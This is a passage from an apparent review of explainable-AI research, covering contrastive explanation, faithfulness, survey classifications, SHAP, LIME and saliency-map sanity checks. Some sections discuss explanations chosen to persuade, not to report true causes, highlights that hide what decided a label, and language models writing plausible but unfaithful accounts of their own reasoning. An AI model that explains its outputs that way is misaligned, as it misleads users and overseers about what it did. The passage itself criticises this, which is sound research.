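The foil reduces five causes to one for the fly, but only to four for the spider, so the formal answer for the spider is longer than "eight legs, not six". Miller proves that changing all the differences together would produce the foil. Changing only the legs would instead give a six-legged animal with eight eyes and no wings, which the classifier labels "Unknown".

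The short answer can still be enough for someone who assumes the animal is either a spider or a beetle, because the leg count then settles which it is. Miller takes this idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a difference between the two causal histories, but not all the causes. Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, had objected that the question only means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would take a full account of both P and not-Q. Miller illustrates the reply with someone who knows only that an animal has four wings. She can explain why the label is "Bee" rather than "Fly" without being able to say what made it "Bee".

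The answer can also be shorter if the questioner already knows some of the differences, because Miller's contrastive explanation leaves those out. If she knows how the eyes and wings of spiders and beetles differ, but not how their legs differ, the explanation only needs to mention the legs.

The short answer would be bad advice, though. Someone who wanted the program to output "Beetle" and edited two legs out of the image would get "Unknown". The loan applicant, by contrast, could have got the same score as her brother by changing one entry on her form. Similarly, the program labels a spider that has lost a leg "Unknown" rather than "Spider" because it has seven legs, and restoring the leg would change the label.

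The question about the octopus has no contrastive cause. The program can't output "Octopus" whatever the features are, so the third condition fails. Miller accepts this and thinks the right response is to tell the person that the foil is impossible.

*Contrastive Explanation* also extends the survey by separating two kinds of question. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with a foil that did not happen, while "why P this time, but Q last time?" compares two real cases, as the loan applicant did when she asked about her brother. Miller found no other research on explainable AI that addressed questions about two real cases, although a study of intensive care doctors had found that some wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. He also criticizes researchers who answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations, one for each outcome, and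 leave the person to find the difference.

### When the whole list is better

The bank's list of points doesn't show the applicant why her brother got the loan, whether or not we call it an explanation. But someone could object that Miller has only made a choice about words. His survey quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to "provide some information about its causal history". On that definition, giving someone a correct list of causes already counts as explaining, even if it is done badly. Miller, however, writes that displaying a causal chain is "not (necessarily)" an explanation.

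Experts are a more serious problem for the argument. An engineer looking for a fault doesn't yet know which cause matters, so a selection made by someone else could leave out the one she needs. She can also select causes herself. Miller's claim that people can't interpret causal chains is about lay users, and he gives no evidence that it applies to engineers.

Some evidence in the survey suggests that lay users can benefit from fuller explanations too. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness (how many of the causes they covered), then tested how well people understood the system. People understood it best when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to use. When the researchers had to trade one quality for the other, completeness helped understanding more, though incorrect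 explanations reduced trust. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. These participants were trying to learn how a system worked over many recommendations, whereas Miller is mostly concerned with questions about a single event. A short contrastive answer suits someone surprised by one label but may be a poor way to learn the table.

Some explanations don't cite causes, such as explaining what happened or what someone meant by a remark. Miller sets these aside at the start. The answer about the octopus also comes close to citing no causes, since it describes the limits of what the program can output and not what led to this output. His argument therefore covers most questions about why a model gave a particular output, but not everything people call explaining.

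### Selecting causes in order to persuade

An explainer who selects causes can choose them for their effect on the listener. Miller acknowledges that the two may want different things. If the aim is to make people trust a system, he writes, persuading them that its decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling them the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better. He also warns that people may realise an explanation is meant to win their trust and treat it as biased.

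Jacovi and Goldberg reject persuasion as a goal. In their view, a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the model decided, even if the decision was right. When the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes an innocent mistake more like a lie.

Jacovi and Goldberg show how this could happen even with an explanation that passes as faithful. In the systems they study, one network highlights some words in a text and a second network labels the text from those words alone. Researchers call the highlights faithful because the second network has no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review by someone disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The first network has learned that the word "Iran" usually goes with negative reviews, and it has also learned from people which words make acceptable highlights. It predicts a negative label from "Iran"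 and therefore highlights "disappointed". The second network receives only "disappointed" and labels the review as negative. The reader sees a sensible reason, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the label.

The positions of the highlighted words can also indicate the label. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a system's label from these positions alone. For one system that labels film reviews as positive or negative, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the system's second network uses the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

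Jacovi and Goldberg take the terms for their diagnosis from Miller's survey. They match causal attribution with faithfulness. The highlights are faithful because one network did choose the words and the other used only those words. The problem is with social attribution, the intentions that people read into behaviour. Someone who sees the highlights may assume that the system summarised the review fairly and then decided. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *aligned* if the model also behaves as people who see the explanation would expect, and they argue that a good explanation must be both faithful and aligned.

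Miller describes a slightly different gap. He thinks someone still has to select from a list of causes and fit the selection to a question. Jacovi and Goldberg want designers to work out what people will infer from an explanation, and then constrain the model so that the inference is true. An answer could fit the question and still lead someone to a false belief about what the system was doing.

Their remedy is to reorder the steps so that the model labels the full text first. A second component then selects some words, and the system checks that the model gives the same label from those words alone. People can now safely take the highlights as evidence for a decision that came first. But the check might not expose the use of "Iran". If the model also labels the single word "disappointed" as negative, that highlight passes, and the reader still doesn't learn what decided the label. Jacovi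 and Goldberg recognise that many highlights could pass and propose choosing those that show why the model preferred one label to another.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, go further and define a successful explanation as one that gives the listener a coherent mental picture of the system, meaning a picture that further observations don't contradict. Faithfulness helps with this, but they don't consider it necessary. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it was going too fast when it hit a hidden bump. People would want to know how the car represented the sign, what caused that representation, and what else contributed to the crash. If an explanation omits any of these, people are likely to guess, and may guess wrong.

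Coherence is easier to test than faithfulness, but the result depends on how hard people look for counterexamples. Someone who thinks that program C keeps track of Mary has a coherent picture of it until they see what it does when John goes to the hall. Jacovi and colleagues accept that the search has to stop somewhere and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough.

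### The questions people ask

User studies give some support to Miller's emphasis on foils. Lim and Dey found that "why not?" was a common question about software that responds to its surroundings. Haynes and colleagues built a virtual aircraft pilot and found that its users particularly wanted information about contrast cases.

People also ask about things that Miller's definition leaves out. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020; Sarah Miller, not Tim) compiled a bank of questions for interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products at IBM, and sorted them into nine categories. Three concern the data a model learned from, its output and its performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it gave a particular output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, what would have to change to get a different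 output, and what could change without affecting the output.

Only two of the nine categories are why-questions. Liao and colleagues derived the categories mainly from existing explanation methods and earlier lists of questions, so they don't measure which questions people most want answered. But they show how few kinds of question a list of causes answers. In their classification, feature attribution for a single output answers only "why?". Methods that find which features would change the output if they were different can also answer "why not?" and "what would have to change?". Liao and colleagues add that in earlier studies explanations usually improved people's understanding of AI systems, but had mixed effects on whether people trusted and accepted them.

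People often ask only "why?" and leave the foil unsaid. A program could ask them for it, or try to infer it from their gestures or where they are looking. If that fails, Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil. A patient who asks why a program diagnosed her with glaucoma, an eye disease, could then see how her results differ from those of a typical person without the disease.

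## Adadi and Berrada's survey and how later surveys sort explanations

Most surveys of explainable AI start from the methods that computer scientists have built, whereas Miller started from how people explain things to each other. Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada wrote *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) as "an entry point" to the field for researchers and practitioners. Earlier surveys had covered particular aspects of the field, such as deep neural networks, but Adadi and Berrada wanted to cover all of it.

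Adadi and Berrada searched six databases and preprints for work published between 2004 and 2018. Their search terms were "intelligible", "interpretable", "transparency", "black box", "understandable", "comprehensible" and "explainable", combined with terms such as "machine learning" and "classifier". They checked titles, abstracts and keywords, then followed the references and citations of the papers they selected. This gave them 381 papers, and they mainly discuss the frequently cited ones.

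The first seven terms describe how easy or hard something is to understand. The search would find a study of how people answer why-questions only if the study also used one of those words, or if a selected paper led to it. Adadi and Berrada report that the term "social science" rarely appears in this literature, although explaining is a form of social interaction. This may be partly because of the search terms they chose.

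### What the field wanted

Adadi and Berrada quote no agreed definition of explainable AI because none existed. DARPA wanted models that people can understand and manage, without losing performance. A group of academics working on fairness, accountability and transparency wanted people outside the field to be able to follow explanations of algorithms and data. The credit-scoring company FICO wanted to open up black-box models while keeping them accurate and trustworthy. These are goals for a system, and someone could accept all three without knowing whether a particular sentence explains a particular output.

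Adadi and Berrada use "interpretability" and "explainability" roughly interchangeably. They point out that words like "understandable" are too vague to formalise because their meaning depends on the user's expertise and preferences. Three years later, Sokol and Flach (2021) still found no generally agreed definitions and set out to define the concept in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*.

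The survey gives four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify decisions, to control a system, to improve it, and to discover things. Controlling and improving a system require facts about the model, because an engineer can't fix a fault without knowing where it is. Discovery is about the world, since Adadi and Berrada hope explainable models will one day teach people hidden laws of biology, chemistry and physics.

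Justifying is harder to classify because Adadi and Berrada's description of it combines two distinctions. They write that when people talk about explaining a decision, they usually want reasons or justifications for that particular outcome, not a description of how the system reasons in general. This combines the distinction between a single decision and the system's general behaviour with the distinction between reasons why a decision is right and the process that produced it. An applicant may well want to know what process led to her own refusal, not hear a defence of it.

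The confusion matters for detecting bias. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, repeat the four reasons and describe justifications as a way to ensure that bias didn't produce a decision. But if a bank's model refused someone a loan because of her ethnicity, her large debts could still justify the refusal, and only an account of what the model based its decision on would expose the bias.

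Adadi and Berrada use the pneumonia project as an example of why hospitals need explanations. They write that extensive testing showed a neural network had inferred a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. But Caruana and colleagues report that the pattern came from another model's readable rules, and that nobody had explained the network.

Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, doubted the value of explanations. He said that people aren't good at explaining their own decisions either, and that anyone can judge an AI system by watching its outputs over time. Adadi and Berrada accept that explanations cost money and aren't always necessary. They think the need depends on how opaque the system is and how serious its mistakes are, so a program that targets advertisements needs less explaining than one that diagnoses patients.

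Watching the model's outputs would not have caught the asthma problem in time. As long as hospitals kept sending asthma patients to intensive care, those patients would have survived about as often as the model predicted. The predictions would have started to fail only after a hospital acted on them.

### The classification

Adadi and Berrada sort methods by three criteria. The first is whether the model is intrinsically interpretable or the explanation comes post hoc. The second is whether the explanation is *global*, covering the model's behaviour as a whole, or *local*, covering one output. The third is whether the method is *model-specific*, working for only one kind of model, or *model-agnostic*, working for any.

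Most of the papers they reviewed concern model-agnostic methods, which they divide into four families:

| Family | What the methods do |
|---|---|
| Visualisation | Fit a simple model to the complex one, or plot how the output changes with a feature |
| Knowledge extraction | Turn what a network has learned into rules, or train a smaller model to imitate it |
| Influence methods | Change an input or an internal part and measure the effect, or trace an output back to the inputs |
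| Example-based explanation | Show typical cases, exceptions, or the smallest change that would lead to a different decision |

The families contain different tools. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output for each value of a feature. If a higher income raises the score of half the applicants and lowers it equally for the rest, the plot is flat. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each applicant, so both effects are visible.

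The survey points out weaknesses in some methods. A simple model fitted to a complex one is not guaranteed to represent it well. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output responds to small changes in the input, explains a change in the output but not the output itself. Using typical cases to explain a model encourages people to overgeneralise, so some methods add exceptions.

### Evaluation and Miller's findings

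Adadi and Berrada found that about 5% of the papers dealt with evaluation. They describe three ways to evaluate explanations. Researchers can have experts use the explanations in their real work, give ordinary people a simplified task, or use a formal measure without any people. Formal measures are most suitable for kinds of model that earlier studies, such as experiments with people, have already validated.

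None of these methods requires checking whether an explanation is faithful, although a formal measure could include such a check. Adadi and Berrada describe an experiment that varied the number of inputs to a model and whether participants could see inside it. Participants were best at predicting the outputs of a transparent model with few inputs. The researchers found no significant difference in how much participants trusted the model or in their prediction errors.

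Adadi and Berrada feature Miller's survey prominently in their discussion of people. They report three of his four main findings, leaving out the one about causes and probabilities. They also remark that post-hoc explanations resemble the way people explain themselves. This resemblance could be a reason to favor post-hoc explanations, but it could equally be a reason to be wary of them, given Norvig's doubts about how well people explain themselves.

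Miller's findings don't affect the classification. It doesn't include the foil or what the questioner already knows, because the survey discusses people in a separate part.

### Four statements in the boxes

The classification is for methods, but each method produces statements, so we can try it on four statements from the earlier cases. The last column of the table isn't part of the survey.

| Statement | Intrinsic or post-hoc | Local or global | Specific or agnostic | What it describes |
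|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If someone goes somewhere then they are there", offered as the reason for program C's "office" | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic | The world of the story |
| "Gage turned his bike because he wanted safety" (GLUCOSE) | Post-hoc, if anything | Local | Agnostic | An event in a story |
| The asthma term in the pneumonia model | Intrinsic | Global | Specific | The model |
| "Eight legs, not six" (Miller's spider) | Intrinsic | Local | Either | The model |

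The classification puts both LIME and the rule about going somewhere under "agnostic", but the rule qualifies too easily. LIME works for any model because it needs only the model's outputs for the inputs it tests, though someone still has to run the model to get them. The rule suits any program that answers "office" because nobody has to run or examine the program.

The sentence about Gage arguably doesn't belong in the table, since no model produced the event. Adadi and Berrada assume that the thing being explained is the original model, which would exclude the sentence, but this assumption is not one of the classification's criteria. They count natural-language explanations among post-hoc methods, and a network trained on GLUCOSE could easily write a similar sentence after another model's answer. GLUCOSE's general rules also look just like rules extracted from a network.

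The survey correctly classifies the pneumonia model as intrinsic and global. Both labels still apply when a doctor mistakes the asthma term for a fact about patients, and neither indicates that the term describes only how the model calculates risk.

In the spider example, a list of all five features falls into the same categories as the answer "eight legs, not six", so Miller's distinction between attribution and explanation is lost. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would lead to a different decision, come closest to his answer, but they would have to list every change needed to get "Beetle", not just the number of legs.

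The survey doesn't classify explanations by whether they are statements about the model. Its closest distinction is between two kinds of rule extraction. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and find rules that match its outputs, while *decompositional* methods derive rules from its individual units. This resembles the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, but it applies to only one technique and assumes that the rules come from the network.

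### A survey that asks about the world

Later surveys have mostly added categories. In a systematic review published in 2021, Vilone and Longo added output format to the existing classifications. The rule about going somewhere and a rule extracted from a network have the same format, so classifying by format doesn't separate them.

Carloni and colleagues required search results to contain a word beginning with "causal" and one beginning with "expla", along with terms for AI, and kept 51 peer-reviewed publications. They divided these into work that criticises explainable AI for neglecting causes, work that uses explainable AI to find causal hypotheses worth testing, and work that uses causal tools to produce explanations. Only three papers openly supported using explanations to find causal hypotheses.

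In one of those three, Zednik and Boelsen do ask what an explanation is about. They compare two uses of the same method. In the first, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that the client would have got the loan with twice the income. In the second, a model estimates the probability that a patient has type 2 diabetes, and the explanation is that the probability would fall if the patient lost weight.

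The bank's model makes the decision, so an explanation of the model also explains what happened to the client. The diabetes model only represents the patient's biology, so losing weight might lower its estimate without lowering the real risk. Carloni and colleagues conclude that such explanations are starting points for research and that scientists still have to test them.

They go too far in describing the explanation as a perfect guide to causes in the bank's case. It is a perfect guide to the effects of changing the application form, but a real rise in income may also increase the client's savings, as in Beckers' example.

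Carloni and colleagues also found this confusion in the word "counterfactual". In explainable AI, it usually means the smallest change to an input that changes a model's prediction. In the theory of causality, it means what would have happened if something had been different. Working that out involves inferring the background circumstances from what did happen, changing the one thing, and then calculating everything that follows. If a loan applicant's income were higher, for example, the calculation would include the extra savings, whereas changing only the income on the form would leave them out.

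But the review's own categories don't follow the distinction. Under causal tools that support explainable AI, it lists both a causal model of a network and a causal model of people at work. Reimers and colleagues describe an image-recognition network as a causal model whose variables include the network's weights and its prediction. Lazzari and colleagues use a causal model to test claims about why employees leave their jobs.

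Sometimes one causal model both explains an AI system and attributes causes in the world. In a system for grading pelvic fractures, a neural network extracts features from scans, and a network of readable probabilities combines them with the patient's age. This second network calculates the grade, so it explains that step whether or not its medical assumptions are right. If they are right, it also describes fractures accurately. It does not explain how the neural network extracts features from the scans.

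Carloni and colleagues think using causal tools to produce explanations is the most promising of the three approaches, partly because a model built on a causal structure is interpretable from the start. *Causality from Bottom to Top* (2024) also proposes combining the two fields. Explainable AI would identify what contributed most to a model's decision, and causal analysis would determine how those factors affect each other. For the pneumonia model, the first step could pick out asthma and the second could reveal the role of intensive care. The combination would be useful, but researchers would have to keep findings about the model separate from findings about patients.

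### Surveys of language models

Language models can write explanations of their own output. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) call these explanations post-hoc narratives that serve to convince people, and deny that they are verifiable records of the computation. Training teaches a model to produce plausible text, and the model has no direct access to its own reasoning.

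Their example is a model that solves a problem about apples. The model writes that there are 10 apples, 3 are eaten and 5 more are collected, which leaves 12. The arithmetic is right, but the model may have reached 12 either by subtracting and adding or by matching the problem to a pattern in its training data. The written steps justify "12" in either case, just as the rule about going somewhere justifies "office".

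Atakishiyev and colleagues also give a formal definition of a local explanation, which builds in a connection to the model. The language model is a function *f*, and the explanation is a simpler function *g* that behaves like *f* for inputs near the prompt *x*. The best *g* minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*; *N*ₓ) + *λ* Ω(*g*),

where *L* measures how far *g* differs from *f* on the nearby inputs *N*ₓ, Ω measures how complicated *g* is, and *λ* sets how much simplicity matters.

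By this standard, the rule about going somewhere can fail. If we rewrite it as a function that returns the last place a person went, it gives the same answer as program C on the original story but a different one as soon as John goes to the hall, and *L* would record that difference.

However, of the four kinds of method that the survey lists as local explanations, only feature attribution comes close to meeting its definition. The other three (natural-language explanations, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval-augmented generation) don't have to meet it, because they don't produce a function *g* and nothing in how they work compares the explanation with *f*.

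In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Atakishiyev and colleagues value it because it ties explanations to facts that people can check, usually facts about the world. If a system retrieved ConceptNet's statement about going somewhere and cited it after answering "office", a reader could confirm that the statement was true. The statement was part of the model's input, so it could have influenced the answer, but checking whether it did would require removing it and running the model again.

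The survey's advice to readers has a similar gap. Because written explanations may be unfaithful, Atakishiyev and colleagues tell people to check whether an explanation supports the answer with sound logic and accurate references. This is a good way to catch a wrong answer, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful, since the apple calculation passes however the model arrived at 12.

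The largest change since 2018 is the space the survey gives to *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out what the parts inside a network do. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe its aim as finding parts *φ*₁ to *φ*ₖ that together approximate the model:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *F*(*φ*₁(*x*), …, *φ*ₖ(*x*))

Here *F* is the way the parts combine. Researchers often find the parts by intervening on a network's internal values. Such an experiment is on the network, so its result could not be a fact about Mary or apples.

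This category does concern the model, but the survey classes it as a form of global explanation, on the old scale from local to global. Whether an explanation describes the model's steps is a separate question from how much of the model it covers. A plot of average outputs, for example, can cover the whole model without describing any steps. Many of the studies the survey lists look for a *circuit*, a group of connected parts that performs one task, such as copying an earlier word. A circuit can explain the steps behind one output without explaining the whole model.

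Other recent surveys organise the same material differently. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the language model they apply to. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) includes language models that explain other machine-learning models. Such a language model could write the rule about going somewhere to explain program C, and the rule would still be post-hoc, local and agnostic, as in the 2018 classification.

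Research on users has also changed less than Adadi and Berrada might have hoped. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of user studies, found that these studies were still sparse and drew on hardly any cognitive or social science.

### In defence of the map

In the surveys' defense, they map methods and arguably don't need to settle what an explanation is. An engineer who has no access to a model's internals needs to know which methods work without that access, and someone who has to explain one refused loan needs a local method. The 2018 classification meets both needs well, and a philosophical argument about the word "explanation" would have delayed it.

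Adadi and Berrada's point about vague terms also supports this defence. If what counts as understandable depends on the user, a single definition could exclude methods that help some people. For example, an engineer debugging a model and a patient asking about a diagnosis may reasonably mean different things by "understandable".

The defence works for methods that have to examine a model to produce an explanation. A partial dependence plot can mislead people, but drawing one requires running the model. The defence works less well for written explanations, since a person or another program can write those from the input and output alone. Listing both in a survey as ways to learn why a model gave an output already assumes something about what they explain.

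A map could deal with this without defining "explanation" by recording, for each method, whether replacing the model with another that gave the same output could change the result. Programs A and C both answer "office". LIME could give different results for them if it tried stories in which John moves last, but the rule about going somewhere would stay the same. A method whose result could change might still be unfaithful, and LIME could not distinguish A from D, which gives the same answers by a different procedure. But the record would separate methods that depend on the model from those that need only its answer.

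## Feature scores: Shapley values and saliency maps

The most common post-hoc methods score each feature of an input. They must run the model to compute the scores, but the scores can still partly reflect the data or the input itself.

SHAP is the most widely used of these methods in science, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. It applies the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain or cost among several people.

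### Dividing an output among features

Suppose several people share a service and have to divide the bill. They could join one at a time, with each person paying whatever their arrival adds. That amount depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of people, *v*(*S*) is the bill for a group *S*, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out person *i*. The fraction containing factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

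For a model, the features take the place of the people, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output, so they satisfy completeness with the average as the reference.

Shapley proved that only this division has a certain set of reasonable properties. For example, the shares add up to the total, and someone who never adds anything gets a share of zero. People often cite this proof as a reason to trust the scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects that the proof applies only once someone has chosen *v*, and that researchers have chosen it in many ways, with very different results.

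The choice is difficult because most models can't run with an input missing, so a method has to put something in its place. It also has to do this for many groups of features, and the number of groups doubles with each extra feature. The 46 features in the pneumonia dataset form about 70 trillion groups, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of the groups.

### Two boxes that always match

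Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much Shapley values depend on how left-out inputs are filled in, with a model whose two inputs are always equal. Suppose, for example, that an application form has one box for having a job and another for drawing a salary. Half the applicants tick both boxes and half tick neither. A ticked box counts as 1 and an empty one as 0. The model returns the value of the job box and ignores the salary box.

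One applicant has ticked both, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the boxes.

Independent replacement fills an unknown box from an applicant chosen at random. Conditional replacement chooses only among applicants who match what is already known. The average outputs are then:

| Boxes known | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
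|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job only | 1 | 1 |
| Salary only | **0.5** | **1** |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the job box joins first, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1 under either rule, and the salary box then adds nothing.

If the salary box joins first, the two rules give different results. Under independent replacement, the average stays at 0.5 until the job box joins and adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the job box 0.5 and the salary box 0. Under conditional replacement, a ticked salary box means the job box is ticked too, so the average rises to 1 when the salary box joins, and the job box adds nothing. Each box gets 0.5 in one order and 0 in the other, so both score 0.25.

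Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. The scores of 0.5 and 0 describe the function, which uses only the job box, while the scores of 0.25 and 0.25 also describe the data, in which the salary box predicts the output just as well as the job box.

Even with independent replacement, the scores depend on the data. If 90% of applicants ticked both boxes, the average output would be 0.9 and the job box would score only 0.1, although the model would be the same.

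### True to the model or to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, but this is hard to calculate, so they approximated it with independent replacement. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) offers more accurate approximations, and the paper on the software package *shapr* (2025) warns that independent replacement is known to mislead when features are highly dependent.

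Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real circumstances from the values entered into the program, because only the entered values cause the output. To find the effect of one value, we should set it and leave the others unchanged, as the clerk does by typing in a higher income. Whether jobs and salaries are correlated in the world is irrelevant to that experiment.

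Sundararajan and Najmi found the problem in a simple model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model uses three of the ten features, but conditional replacement also gave scores to the other seven. Someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it doesn't. They also point out that if no two people in the data share a value for any feature, any one feature identifies the person, so every feature gets the same score.

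However, independent replacement creates inputs that never occur in real data. It could combine an age of 19 with 30 years at the same address. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be unreliable, but it still affects the scores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a paper that Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, argue that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model on real loans and then replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they chose the features by independent replacement. This was almost bound to happen. In a linear model, such as theirs, a feature's independent score is

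*φ*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ),

where *β*ᵢ is its weight, *x*ᵢ its value and *μ*ᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the model's total falls when the average replaces the value.

For their other case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a type of model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional replacement identified more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model didn't use.

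However, an explanation can be true to the data without identifying causes in the world. Conditional replacement gives credit to any gene that is correlated with a cause, even if that gene isn't a cause itself. Some false leads are acceptable when a biologist is choosing genes for further tests, but not when a patient is choosing a treatment.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes filling the gaps with the values that would result if someone set the known features in the world. If having a job causes people to draw a salary, giving someone a salary would not give them a job, so the job box scores 0.5 and the salary box scores 0. If drawing a salary caused people to have a job instead, each box would score 0.25. The method requires someone to supply the causal relationships.

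Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the question is what a program did with its inputs. Chen and colleagues also consider independent replacement the best choice for most uses of explainable AI.

### When a feature scores zero

Researchers often average the size of each feature's SHAP scores over many inputs and discard features with low averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this can fail even when the average is exactly zero. They constructed a function on ring-shaped data that depends on both features, although one scores zero at every point on the ring.

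Suppose, for example, that a different model with the same two boxes outputs 0 if neither is ticked, 1 if both are, 1 if only the job box is, and 2 if only the salary box is. For an applicant who ticked both, the job box raises the average output from 0.5 to 1 if it is added first, but lowers it from 1.5 to 1 if it is added second. The two effects cancel, so the job box scores zero. It also scores zero for applicants who ticked neither. Yet when both boxes are ticked, unticking only the job box changes the output from 1 to 2.

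Shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores fixes this. The shuffled data would include people who ticked only one box, and for them the job box does not score zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature scores zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model doesn't depend on it for any of those combinations. They also prove that a feature with a small average score on shuffled data is safe to discard, even when the scores are calculated with the approximation that most SHAP software uses.

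### LIME

LIME makes slightly altered copies of an input, runs the original model on each, and fits its simple model to the results. The simple model is usually linear, and its weights are the scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested LIME with 100 random copies of each input.

These weights are slopes, so they measure something different from Shapley values. In a linear model, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a Shapley value of zero for income, because her income doesn't move her score away from the average. LIME would still give her income a positive weight if earning more would raise her score.

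If the model is linear, LIME recovers it, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). For other models, a close fit shows that the slopes reproduce the outputs for inputs similar to the copies, but not how the model calculated those outputs or what it would do with less similar inputs.

A perfect fit can even be useless. Suppose LIME receives only the bank's decisions, not its points, and the copies of the applicant with 571 points all get between 551 and 591 points. The bank refuses every copy, so a flat line fits perfectly and every feature scores zero. Copies that varied more would include some that the bank accepts, but the slopes would then average the model's behaviour over a wider range of applicants.

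### Saliency maps and randomised networks

For an image, the features are usually pixels, and their scores form a picture called a saliency map. People tend to find a map convincing if it highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. They tested a large network that recognised objects in photographs and smaller ones that recognised digits or clothing. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

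In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map couldn't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The methods gave very different results:

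- **Gradients** measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. These maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers.
- **Guided Backpropagation** calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, failed too.
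- **Integrated Gradients** adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The bird remained visible in its maps, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost as soon as the randomising began.

The bird stayed visible in the Integrated Gradients maps partly because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the image itself appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a network, and Guided Backpropagation's maps looked very similar to that output. Those maps may have shown accurately where the edges in the photograph were, but that is information about the photograph rather than the network.

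Later work made the failures look less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate networks to report one or the other, so the researchers knew which object a correct map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different for a random network. The result of the original test evidently depended on the task.

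Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Guided Backpropagation beat both plain and integrated gradients on another test. This test blurs parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes most where the scores are highest. They give two reasons why the tests disagree.

One problem with the randomisation test is that it rewards noise. A method that produced only random dots would get an excellent score, because two such pictures have almost nothing in common. Gradients in these networks resemble noise, which could help them pass. Running a method twice on the same network would expose one that draws random dots, but not gradients, which are the same each time.

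The other reason is that randomising the later layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that bypass layers. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one of these networks, and its outputs for 1,000 kinds of object still correlated with the originals.

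The test is still useful for finding methods that ignore the network, but a pass is very little evidence of faithfulness. Researchers sometimes treat it as stronger evidence. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) interprets a large change in its maps after randomisation as a sign that they highlight what the model really sees.

### An impossibility theorem

Even if a method's scores depend on the model, they may not help anyone predict what the model will do. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large group of methods can do no better than guessing on questions such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan.

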